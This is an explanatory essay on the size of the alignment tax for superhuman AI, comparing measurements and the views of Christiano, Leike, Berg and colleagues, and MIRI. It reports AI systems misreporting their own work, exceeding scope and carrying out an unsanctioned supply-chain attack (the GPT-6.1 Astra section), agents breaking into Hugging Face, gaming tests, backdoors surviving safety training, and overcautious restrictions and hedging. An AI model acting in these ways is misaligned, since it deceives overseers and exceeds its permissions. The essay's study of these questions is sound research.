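# How Large the Alignment Tax Will Be for Superhuman AI

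## What an alignment tax is and how its size is measured

The alignment tax is the extra money, researcher time, computing power, or months of delay needed to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that tries to do what its developers intend, compared with an equally capable system built without that care. The tax can also take the form of ability that the finished system lacks. Its size matters mostly because of competition. Nearly every developer will bother with alignment if the tax is small, but developers who skip it will pull ahead if the tax is large.

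Predictions of the alignment tax vary widely for superhuman AI, meaning systems whose work on important tasks is better than people can produce or reliably judge. Some researchers expect the tax to be negative, because alignment work makes a system more useful. Others expect years of delay, and some think no amount of extra spending or effort would be enough to align such a system today. The predictions vary partly because researchers disagree about AI and partly because they are measuring different things.

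### What counts as alignment

A common definition of alignment comes from Paul Christiano, who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns the AI's motives. If an AI assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because only its belief is wrong. Teaching it more about the operator's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

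Under this narrow definition, the alignment tax does not include money that developers spend on making a system better informed. Strictly, it also excludes money spent on locking the system inside a secure computer, which Christiano treats as a different approach to the same danger. He admits that his definition is "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system. That imprecision limits how precise any estimate of the tax can be.

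Contributors to LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI alignment, describe two extremes in its entry on the alignment tax. At "No Tax", aligning a system does not reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At "Max Tax", aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. They expect the actual tax to fall between these extremes. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (Berg et al., 2024) extends the scale beyond No Tax to include alignment methods that make a system more capable than its unaligned counterpart.

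### Leike's three kinds of tax

Jan Leike, who worked on aligning OpenAI's early language models, sorted alignment taxes by form in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His figures date from the time of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but the categories still apply.

A performance tax is ability that a model loses through alignment. A language model starts out as a pretrained or base model, a network that has learned only to continue text. OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. The first InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI won back most of the loss,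 though not all, by mixing pretraining text into the later training. Practitioners still measure the tax in benchmark points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises stopping reinforcement learning when the loss passes an acceptable threshold, typically 2–5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Leike also counts losses that benchmarks miss. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and found more users, though he notes that the products differed in other ways too. On Christiano's definition, those restrictions arguably aren't part of the tax, because they don't change the system's aims, but they still make the product less useful to customers.

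A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning a model, including the RLHF code, computing power, researchers, and pay for the people who write and rate answers. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT's development tax was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. The boundary of this category is unclear. One could count the whole alignment research community's work toward the development tax on future advanced AI, since that work is needed to find a method that works at any scale. Leike excludes it for existing models because they don't need such a method.

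A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. In Leike's description, staff collect prompts and demonstrations, fine-tune the model on them, collect comparisons, train reward models, run the reinforcement learning and have people evaluate the result. Each step typically needs some debugging. The whole process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, his team could produce a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

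### Turning lost performance into compute

An alignment tax measured in benchmark points is hard to interpret, because nobody knows what three points of translation quality are worth. Leike suggests measuring how much more compute the aligned model needs, when people use it, to match the unaligned model's performance. If the unaligned model scores Z on a task, the aligned model scores Z′, and the aligned model needs T% more compute to raise its score from Z′ to Z, then the tax is T%.

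An easy way to use more compute is to have the model write several answers and keep the best one, which researchers call best-of-n. If the aligned model needs best-of-two on every task to match its unaligned counterpart, it uses twice as much compute to run, and the tax is 100%. If it needs best-of-four on only 10% of tasks, Leike calculates the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%.

Leike's 40% doesn't quite follow from his own rule. Always writing two answers gives a tax of 100% because it adds one answer to the one the model would have written anyway. Best-of-four adds three answers, so using it on a tenth of tasks gives a tax of 30%. In general, using best-of-n on a fraction p of tasks gives a tax of p(n − 1). Leike's figure is right if the model writes four new answers after someone rejects its first one.

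A 100% tax in this unit means double the running cost. That is far below Max Tax, where no amount of extra compute restores the lost performance, so T has no finite value.

The unit is attractive because it converts into money. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since business customers who use a model through an API can switch suppliers easily. He would accept a far higher tax for AI systems that do alignment research, which have no customers to lose. But the conversion works only if at least one of the four sampled answers is good and a person or scoring program can identify it. Sampling doesn't help, for example, with a request the model always refuses. Picking the best answer also adds a cost that Leike's calculation leaves out.

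### Paying the tax or reducing it

In a 2020 talk, Christiano distinguished paying the alignment tax from reducing it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *alignment tax*, paying it can mean persuading individual developers to accept the tax, or helping groups of them coordinate so that all accept it. Researchers can reduce the tax by advancing algorithms that are easy to align until they catch up with the rest, or by working out aligned versions of the algorithms that developers already use.

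Reducing the tax and coordinating between developers both depend on what developers are willing to pay. Contributors to LessWrong describe the goal of reduction as finding, for any algorithm that might turn out unaligned, an aligned version whose extra cost developers would accept. For a concrete proposal, this means that a leading developer can afford the training and that the finished system does the work people want. Coordination makes the cost easier to bear because rivals bear it too. Leike argues that in a highly competitive market, firms can't afford a significant tax unless someone enforces alignment standards on everyone. Even without competition, a weaker product would be worth less to its customers, and each day of delay would cost revenue.

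### Compared with what?

All of these figures compare an aligned system with an unaligned one, and the answer depends heavily on which unaligned system one picks.

Measured against the base model, the alignment tax is far below zero. Leike observes that base models are hard to use because they "aren't trying to help you". When OpenAI had people compare answers to prompts from its customers' playground, on average they preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion, even though the larger model had a few worked examples in its prompt. Leike suspects that most customers would prefer InstructGPT even if OpenAI spent a lot of extra compute on the base model. Berg and colleagues make the same kind of comparison when they point out that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model.

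No competitor would sell the base model, though. A corner-cutting developer would also use RLHF, but would tell the raters to reward helpful answers without regard to harm. A commenter on Berg and colleagues' post raised this objection, doubting that dropping the preference for harmlessness would hurt capabilities and suspecting that it would improve them. Berg and colleagues replied that RLHF changes GPT-4 in ways that go far beyond refusals. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the corner-cutting developer can also train for helpfulness with RLHF.

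The measured size of the tax depends on the baseline. Suppose a base model completes 40 of 100 customer tasks, the same model after helpfulness-only training completes 80, and the fully aligned version completes 76. Alignment has then raised performance by 90% relative to the base model but lowered it by 5% relative to the helpfulness-only model. Only the 5% measures what a company gives up to a less careful rival.

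Two other commenters found different gaps. One held that alignment spending carries a positive tax whenever the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere, even if the spending improved the model. The other pointed out that alignment work might make AI more useful on average while the nearest safe version of a transformative system remains harder to build than the nearest dangerous one. For superhuman AI, we need to know how hard the safe version is to build, and the usefulness of today's chatbots is weak evidence about that.

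An unaligned system may be extremely capable and still deliver nothing its operator asked for, because it is not trying to do what the operator wants. If developers knew this in advance, the alignment tax would hardly matter, because nobody would want the cheaper product. But an unaligned system might do good work through testing and the first months of sales. Its developer would then gain a real lead for a while, and might not know that anything was wrong with the system. Competitive pressure therefore depends on what developers who cut corners believe they are getting.

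Measuring the tax also requires specifying how safe the aligned model must be. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a preprint by a single independent author, defines the tax as the capability a model loses in reaching a set safety target, such as a maximum rate of violations on a given test. Without a target, a developer can report a smaller tax by stopping alignment work earlier.

### When people can no longer judge the work

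Leike calls his own time estimates flawed because at some point developers can't align more capable models with the same techniques. RLHF depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. They can do this for a summary of a news article, but with a long proof or a large piece of software, they may see only which answer looks better. The reward model then learns to predict what looks better, and the language model is trained to produce it. Leike proposes having AI help people evaluate answers, but the infrastructure for that was still under development when he wrote. A drop from nine months to three on the old pipeline is therefore weak evidence of how long a new one will take.

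Measures of the alignment tax fail along with the alignment methods, because a score needs a grader, best-of-four needs someone to choose, and a safety target needs a test that catches violations. Canale distinguishes observed alignment, which is the result of the current evaluation, from true alignment, which also counts the failures nobody has found. In a small pilot he planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, in open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Training that targeted the known trigger removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples, but safety training designed without knowledge of the trigger left the backdoor in place at four of the five model sizes. A developer who didn't know about the trigger could easily have mistaken the resources spent on that safety training for the whole tax. The pilot used light fine-tuning and two-choice questions,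 and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

He also has a mathematical reason to distrust extrapolation from small models. Suppose the effort needed to control each risk is a·N^α, where N is model size and the exponent α differs between risks. On a log-log plot, the slope of total effort is then an average of the exponents, weighted by each risk's current share of the effort. As models grow, the fast-growing risks take up more of the total, and the slope rises toward the largest exponent. Its rate of increase equals the weighted variance of the exponents, which is never negative. In a hypothetical example, one risk has exponent 0.5 and makes up 90% of the effort, and another has exponent 1.2 and makes up 10%. The slope is 0.57, so alignment seems to need a shrinking share of a budget proportional to model size. In a model a thousand times larger, the second risk makes up 93% of the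 effort and the slope is about 1.15, so alignment takes a growing share of that budget. The result applies only if real risks follow fixed power laws, which they may not. If they do, slopes measured on small models will be too low for larger ones.

### Five views of the size

Estimates of the tax for advanced AI fall roughly into five views, which mostly use different units. Berg and colleagues hold the most optimistic view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano says he aims to make aligned AI competitive with unaligned AI. He contrasts his approach with that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the alignment problem. Christiano, who disagrees with MIRI, says it is more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities and probably thinks it is impossible to align "prosaic" AI, meaning systems built along current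 lines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, measured the tax as added development time in a 2017 essay on the EA Forum's reading list.

| View | Who holds it | Unit | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment pays for itself | Berg and colleagues | Capability gained | The spread of RLHF; GPT-4 against its base model; a survey of over 100 alignment researchers |
| Aligned AI can nearly match unaligned AI | Christiano | Ability relative to an unaligned rival | Training methods in which AI helps people judge AI; his expectation that solvable problems tend to be fairly easy |
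| Alignment adds years | Yudkowsky | Calendar time | Comparison with other engineering that has to work the first time |
| A much narrower AI is an acceptable price for safety | MIRI, as AI Impacts reports Christiano's account | Capability given up | A difference in priorities that Christiano describes, not a measurement |
| Alignment has no price yet | MIRI, as AI Impacts reports Christiano's account | None | The judgement that aligning AI built along current lines is probably impossible |

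## The view that alignment pays for itself

The most optimistic of the five views relies on competition between firms. In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, Cameron Berg and colleagues assume that nobody can stop the financial pressure on firms to build more powerful AI. That pressure discourages safety techniques that reduce performance, but even firms that care nothing about safety would adopt a technique that made models both safer and more capable, to keep up with their rivals. In the best case Berg and colleagues imagine, the technique removes the risk of a catastrophe for humanity and improves capabilities so much that nobody could compete without it.

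Berg and colleagues call the idea of such a technique "fairly speculative and optimistic" and don't claim that anyone has found one. They do claim that weaker examples already exist and that alignment researchers have been too quick to assume a trade-off. They accept that developers would still face some choices between a little more performance and a little more alignment, but a good technique would leave the system better on both counts than its unaligned counterpart.

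They were prompted partly by their survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capabilities work than they were. But these answers are about attitudes, and a researcher can think such projects are worth doing and still expect safe superhuman AI to take extra years.

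The main technique they cite is RLHF, which the leading labs all adopted, probably more because customers wanted models that follow instructions and converse naturally than out of concern about catastrophe. They also cite process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. They credit it with making OpenAI's o1 models reason better than earlier models and do four times better on a measure of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests. However, a commenter pointed out that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that o1 used process supervision.

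Berg and colleagues are most excited by an example that is still hypothetical. Human brains seem to run routines that take other people's interests into account, such as empathy and the ability to model another mind. The researchers suspect that an AI built around similar routines would cooperate better and by default would not want to harm people.

### The early measurements

Evidence that large models can gain from alignment goes back to 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues tested a prompt as a very low-effort alignment method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Two Anthropic researchers on the team wrote 14 fictional conversations, totaling about 4,600 words, between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The team placed this text before each test question and compared the results with and without it, using models from 13 million to 52 billion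 parameters.

The prompt lowered small models' scores on two tests of Python programming but raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it reduced accuracy slightly regardless of model size, though changes in formatting had a much larger effect. The prompt also took up more than half of the text these models could read at once. The team avoided this by training a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt that the original gave with it. Human testers preferred the prompted model to this version only about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive alignment methods might still reduce performance.

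*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes a more intensive method, which turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for some 13,000 training prompts and ranked outputs for another 33,000, and the reinforcement learning used 31,000 more. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. The drop suggests that part of the gain came from making GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use, since a better prompt could recover some of it.

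InstructGPT's losses, which OpenAI partly reversed with pretraining text, were on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of completing descriptions of everyday events (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues worried that such losses would encourage people to use unaligned models. When they mixed in eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning example, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three. They also tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading-comprehension scores.

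Aligning InstructGPT took little compute. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a quadrillion operations per second. The supervised and reinforcement-learning runs for the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 and 60, together under 2% of that. Leike's guess of 5–20% for the same model is presumably higher because he also counts staff and raters. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was more cost-effective at the time than training larger models. This is stronger evidence for a negative tax than a higher score would be, because it compares alignment with other uses of the same money.

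Anthropic's researchers found in a 2022 paper, which Berg and colleagues quote, that RLHF made models below about 10 billion parameters perform worse and larger ones perform better. They concluded that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". If so, the alignment tax should keep falling as models grow.

### Base and aligned models in 2025 and 2026

Newer measurements fit that pattern only in part. Some large gains mostly reflect whether a model answers in the expected format. On *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for detecting fake news, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored about 5% and the instruction-tuned version 50%, mainly because the base model didn't follow the required output format. Qwen3-8B scored 61% as a base model and 64% after tuning, and in one of the benchmark's settings the base model scored higher, 83% to 60%.

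Other gains look more like better reasoning. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) blocked a model's preferred next words and tested whether it could still solve problems it had solved before. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the base version of Gemma-3-12B still solved 25% of them under the mildest blocking, and the tuned version solved 90%. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 8% and 48%. Tuning made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B, though, and little difference to any model family on factual questions.

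Results on how tuning affects knowledge are mixed. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested what models know about real-world statistics, tuned models matched or beat their base versions overall in all five pairs, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B did worse after tuning in every subject area, as expected of small models. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reviews several studies in which RLHF reduced factual accuracy, but in its own experiments reasoning models recalled structured knowledge better than their base versions.

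*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) is useful because it varies the strength of alignment within one system. Raising the alignment setting from 0 to 2 increased Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 56.4 to 61.1, but lowered its score on GSM8K, a maths test, from 82.2 to 65.5. The same change lowered Llama-3.1-8B's maths score by only about two points and raised its truthfulness score by almost seven. The researchers describe the overall loss of reasoning ability as slight, which is hard to reconcile with Qwen's 17-point drop.

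*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports the most lopsided result against aligned models. It compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on predicting 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Its advantage grew with model size, so the alignment tax on this task increased with scale. On games played only once, where people stay closer to textbook behaviour, aligned models predicted better about four times as often as base models. Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference to raters, who reward fair and cooperative answers. Aligned models therefore learn to predict behaviour that people endorse, while real players bluff and retaliate.

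Nearly all these comparisons use the base model as the baseline, so they are good evidence that tuning as a whole is often a net benefit, but little evidence about whether a careful developer would outcompete a careless one. Outsiders can't compare some models even with their base versions. Phi-4's developers, for instance, didn't release its base version because of safety concerns.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

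In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was poorly aligned. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help but worse at telling users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI planned to find the cause while it kept refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests raise*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after the cancellation.

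This supports the view that alignment pays for itself, since OpenAI couldn't earn anything from the extra capability of a model it wasn't willing to release. Better alignment work would have been worth the revenue of the whole launch. But the delay was also a time-to-deployment tax, because a developer with a lower bar for release could have sold the more capable model in October. Some of the two months may have gone into GPT-6.2's other improvements, so two months is only a rough upper limit on the delay alignment caused.

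OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, also told the Journal that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade off." An agent that stops at the limit of its permissions may also give up at ordinary obstacles, a behavior OpenAI calls laziness. GPT-6.1 had become less lazy but worse at staying within scope.

OpenAI rejected the model before any customer could. The company had recently found that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it had paused some of its training. Its decision is stronger evidence about what a developer under heavy scrutiny will do than about whether the market would have punished the release.

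### Whether buyers reward what they can't check

Buyers notice some alignment failures, so an assistant that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files will lose customers. But a buyer usually can't tell whether an agent stayed within its permissions when nobody was watching, or whether its report of a successful test is true. If careful and careless products look the same, they will sell for about the same price, and the careful developer can't recover the extra cost.

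Developers advertise alignment. OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model that preceded GPT-6.1. OpenAI had used difficult or impossible tasks to test whether a model would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI evidently thinks customers care about alignment.

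That number could have misled a customer who relied on it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others depend on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's test ranked the two models in the opposite order. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Still, both testers had far more expertise and access than an ordinary business customer.

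Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies whether prices could restrain misaligned agents after firms have put them to work. In the model of Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but can't control the split. If the agent diverts an amount b, it stops at the point where

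m × (marginal profit from useful work) = ψ / (b₀ + b).

Here m is the fraction of profit that people expect to keep, given the chance of an economy-wide loss, and ψ and b₀ describe how much the agent gains from the unauthorised task. Take made-up values of ψ = 2 and b₀ = 1. With a marginal profit of 1 and no risk of loss (m = 1), the agent diverts 1 unit. Diversion leaves firms with less useful AI work, so they hire fewer people and wages fall, which raises the marginal profit on the remaining useful work. If the marginal profit rises to 1.25 and m stays at 1, diversion falls to 0.6. But diversion by many agents also makes an economy-wide loss more likely. If that lowers m to 0.8 while the marginal profit stays at 1, diversion rises to 1.5.

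Markets can therefore discourage misbehaviour or make it worse, and the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. When all firms pay for more verification of what agents do, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the benefit. Pinter finds that firms can raise human welfare if they jointly shift some spending from AI capacity to verification, which is closer to coordination than to alignment paying for itself. His estimate that diversion is currently low uses parameter values suggested by AI models, so it isn't strong evidence about real firms.

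Berg and colleagues' argument works even if buyers don't value trustworthiness, as long as the technique that improves alignment also produces capabilities that buyers can see. The question is then whether a competitor could get those capabilities without the alignment.

### Techniques that a competitor could split

One critic of the essay argued that most of its examples are techniques that can serve either alignment or capability. For example, an AI agent becomes more capable if it reviews its plans for cost and effectiveness before acting. Checking the ethical consequences as well makes it safer but slightly slower, so that check has a small positive tax. Berg and colleagues accepted this for plan review but argued that other techniques inherently improve both alignment and capability, and gave RLHF as the best example.

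RLHF doesn't fit that description well, since a developer who cuts corners can use it to train for helpfulness alone. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's when someone explicitly asked for toxic text. Training it to follow instructions had also made it better at following bad ones. Another critic noted that people could use RLHF to train spambots as well as systems that catch them, and thought the spambots would be easier to train.

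A commenter suggested another route, training models on large synthetic datasets that show good values or powerful AIs obeying people. Firms already have reasons to produce synthetic data for capabilities, so the additional cost might be low. Berg and colleagues agreed that the tax could be negative. It could also be close to zero, since a rival could produce the same capability data without the examples of good behaviour.

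The AI with built-in concern for others is a better candidate for a technique that can't be split. One objection is that an agent pursuing goal A must do worse at A if it must also serve goal B. Berg and colleagues reply that developers should make other people's interests part of the agent's own goals, so the goals don't conflict. This solves the problem inside the agent, but a rival's agent that cares only about its customer can still do everything the considerate agent does, plus things the considerate agent would refuse to do.

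For this view to hold, concern for others would have to provide skills that an indifferent agent couldn't learn. Berg and colleagues suspect that it might, because many social skills could depend on it. Shapira and colleagues found that current alignment training made models worse at predicting how people behave over repeated dealings. That is mildly discouraging, though they didn't test the kind of system that Berg and colleagues have in mind. In any case, a superhuman agent could probably learn to predict people very well without caring about them.

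### When the approvers are outmatched

Raters had trouble telling better answers from worse ones even with much weaker models. Askell and colleagues had contractors compare models of different sizes and converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Scores rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters but barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe the two largest models were equally capable and blamed the raters, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly.

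Raters can also reward the wrong thing. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to value humility, and they suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When the model was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. That mistake is easy to spot, but on harder tasks, both raters and customers choosing between products might reward an answer that merely looks careful.

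One critic thinks RLHF makes the alignment problem worse because it teaches models to avoid actions that people recognise as bad, so the remaining failures are the ones nobody sees, and the models become valuable enough for firms to build more of them. GPT-6.1's false accounts of its own work are a failure that users could easily miss. OpenAI caught it with tests designed to look for it, and there is no public evidence that training on human approval caused it. Still, the case shows that a model can become more capable and less honest at the same time, which counts against the idea that alignment is just another capability.

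Berg and colleagues agree that RLHF probably won't scale, but they reply that today's models would be more dangerous without it, since it is why models refuse by default to explain how to make anthrax. They regard RLHF as an early example of a potentially vast set of techniques, most of them undiscovered. That is a reasonable argument for looking for such techniques, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the tax for superhuman AI.

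Ouyang and colleagues were similarly cautious in 2022. They wrote that their approach didn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but that RLHF was an important building block in several proposals for aligning them. They also found it hopeful that InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, even though such examples were rare in its training. Perhaps a model could likewise learn to be helpful on tasks that nobody can check, although anyone who reads French could have checked InstructGPT's French. Researchers have since studied this kind of generalisation by having weaker models supervise stronger ones.

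## The view that aligned AI can nearly match unaligned AI

Paul Christiano makes a weaker claim than Berg and colleagues. He thinks researchers may find ways of aligning an AI system that are efficient enough for a careful developer to compete with a careless one, but he doesn't expect alignment to make the system better. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he called competitiveness "a key desideratum" and gave reasons why the alignment problem might turn out to be easy, but he didn't put a percentage on the tax.

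He cares about competitiveness because he doubts that people could just decline to use unaligned AI. In 2021 he told Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety research podcast, that if AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people have no nice way to opt out of delegating to it. He pictured a world with 10 billion humans and 100 billion human-level AI systems, where the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to take the work back.

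### A narrower problem

Some of Christiano's optimism comes from his narrow definition of alignment, which covers only an AI's motives and which he now calls "intent alignment". By his account, MIRI uses "aligned AI" to mean an AI that produces good outcomes when someone runs it, a definition he strongly rejects. MIRI's definition also covers the AI's judgement, so the same system could have a small alignment tax under Christiano's definition and a large one under MIRI's.

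Christiano also focuses on the kind of AI that developers are likely to build anyway. In these systems, training searches through many possible policies (ways of behaving) for one that works well in practice. If researchers can align that process, developers can keep their most capable methods and add only the alignment step. He expects different algorithms to share many subproblems, so he doesn't need to guess which one will win. He doubts that the final method will look much like the current pseudocode for iterated amplification, his own training proposal.

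One of Christiano's interviewers had heard people at MIRI describe their goal as an AI that could copy a strawberry without messing anything else up too badly. Christiano agreed that a good alignment method should make this possible, and he thought there were probably many ways to build a very smart agent that makes strawberries. But he said the example makes it easy to overlook competitiveness, since it's odd to ask whether an AI copies a strawberry as well as a rival's AI does.

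### Aligning only the next generation

Christiano thinks people only have to align systems slightly smarter than themselves, which will then help align the next ones, rather than design an AI that stays aligned through every later improvement. After a small number of large modifications, the AIs would be so much smarter than people that today's alignment work would be obsolete. They would also know far more about the systems they needed to align. They might even cope by agreeing not to build anything more dangerous. He says MIRI is more inclined to treat whatever an aligned AI goes on to build as part of the original problem.

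He illustrates this with animal breeding. MIRI's researchers often compare AI training to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures with goals of their own. Christiano thinks a person who deliberately tried to breed a docile, friendly animal modestly smarter than humans might well succeed. According to him, MIRI replies that nobody could breed an animal that would stay friendly after radical changes in its intelligence or situation. Christiano doesn't see why the breeder would need to, because a friendly animal slightly smarter than its breeder could help breed the next one.

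Christiano says the two sides made little headway on this. He thinks MIRI expects things to unravel gradually over the generations, while he expects each generation to bring smarter minds to preventing that. Made-up numbers illustrate how much the difference matters. If every hand-over has a 5% chance of failing, ten in a row succeed about 60% of the time. If the risk starts at 5% and halves with each generation, all ten succeed about 90% of the time. Christiano concluded that it is "very hard to know".

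One weakness of the comparison is that an AI might know what it is being selected for. A breeder can learn a lot by watching a dog because the dog doesn't know that the breeder is selecting for friendliness.

In a December 2022 debate with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture, Christiano sketched how AI could help people supervise AI. Developers would train a "planning" AI by sampling some of its decisions and judging them with the help of a "supervisor" AI. The two would share one network and see the same data, so the supervisor should improve as the planner does. If the judgements were good enough, any action that the planner knew people would dislike on reflection would predictably earn a low reward, and training would select a planner that tries to act well. Christiano said the approach could fail mainly in two ways, because the judgements could be too poor or the planner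 could behave well in training but pursue other aims later.

Alfour worried that even a well-behaved planner might build, or become part of, a larger system that nobody could align. Christiano thought this only shifted the problem to a later system. The supervisor is supposed to judge a plan by its consequences, including those for alignment, so a plan to build a dangerous successor should already get a low score. If it doesn't, he argued, the fault lies in how developers judge today's system. Alfour wasn't persuaded, because he expected consequences to become harder to see as systems grew more complex.

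OpenAI adopted a version of the hand-over as company policy in 2023 with *Introducing Superalignment*. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use vast amounts of compute to "iteratively align superintelligence". The company admitted that it didn't yet know how to steer an AI much smarter than people.

### The 2019 guesses

Christiano told AI Impacts there was at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve alignment on paper in advance, with "no additional engineering effort required", in which case the tax would be about zero. He also put the odds that a non-trivial problem exists at about two to one, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that developers would get AI that tries to do what they want without any special method.

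If the chance of a paper solution applies only to the cases where there is a real problem, the probability of a tax near zero is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, or about 56%. Christiano didn't do this calculation, and if his guess about paper solutions already included the cases with no problem, the total could be as low as a third. He also called all his numbers "very made up" and said he would give different ones if asked again.

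He bases these guesses on his experience with algorithms. If you generate random algorithmic problems, he says, many will be impossible, many of the rest will take a year to solve, and many of the remainder will take ten or a hundred. Few are both possible and enormously hard, especially if they can be stated cleanly. He counts factoring large numbers as an exception, since researchers have worked on it for a very long time. He has seen many problems resist early attempts and then be solved after ten years of work, so he learns little from a few failed attempts at alignment.

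This is a reasonable prior for clean problems, but Christiano concedes that messier ones are more likely to need a lot of work, and alignment does not yet have a clean statement that everyone accepts. His ten-year timescale is also a problem. The research may cost little compared with what advanced AI is worth, but it helps only if it finishes in time.

His argument doesn't require a method that works forever. He considered the possibility that no method is perfectly scalable, meaning one that lets developers take an arbitrarily sophisticated AI, "turn the crank", and get an equally sophisticated aligned one. He said this wouldn't necessarily be damning, because developers might still manage it almost all the time, and he would then want to know how large the gap was. A small gap would mean a small alignment tax, and the hand-over makes a gap easier to tolerate because each method has to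 work only on the next few systems.

He would be much more worried to learn that nothing like current techniques could work and that any AI built with them would kill everyone. Even then he would be less pessimistic than MIRI, since people might choose not to build such an AI if the evidence could convince a reasonably broad group. He would come close to MIRI's pessimism only if the problem were unsolvable and nobody could explain why any better than MIRI already had.

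### Getting it right inside a large organisation

According to Christiano, part of MIRI's position is that "doing things right generally seems a lot harder than doing them." Even if theory shows that alignment is only a little hard, a giant organisation still has to carry out the extra steps amid the chaos of getting a new system to work at all.

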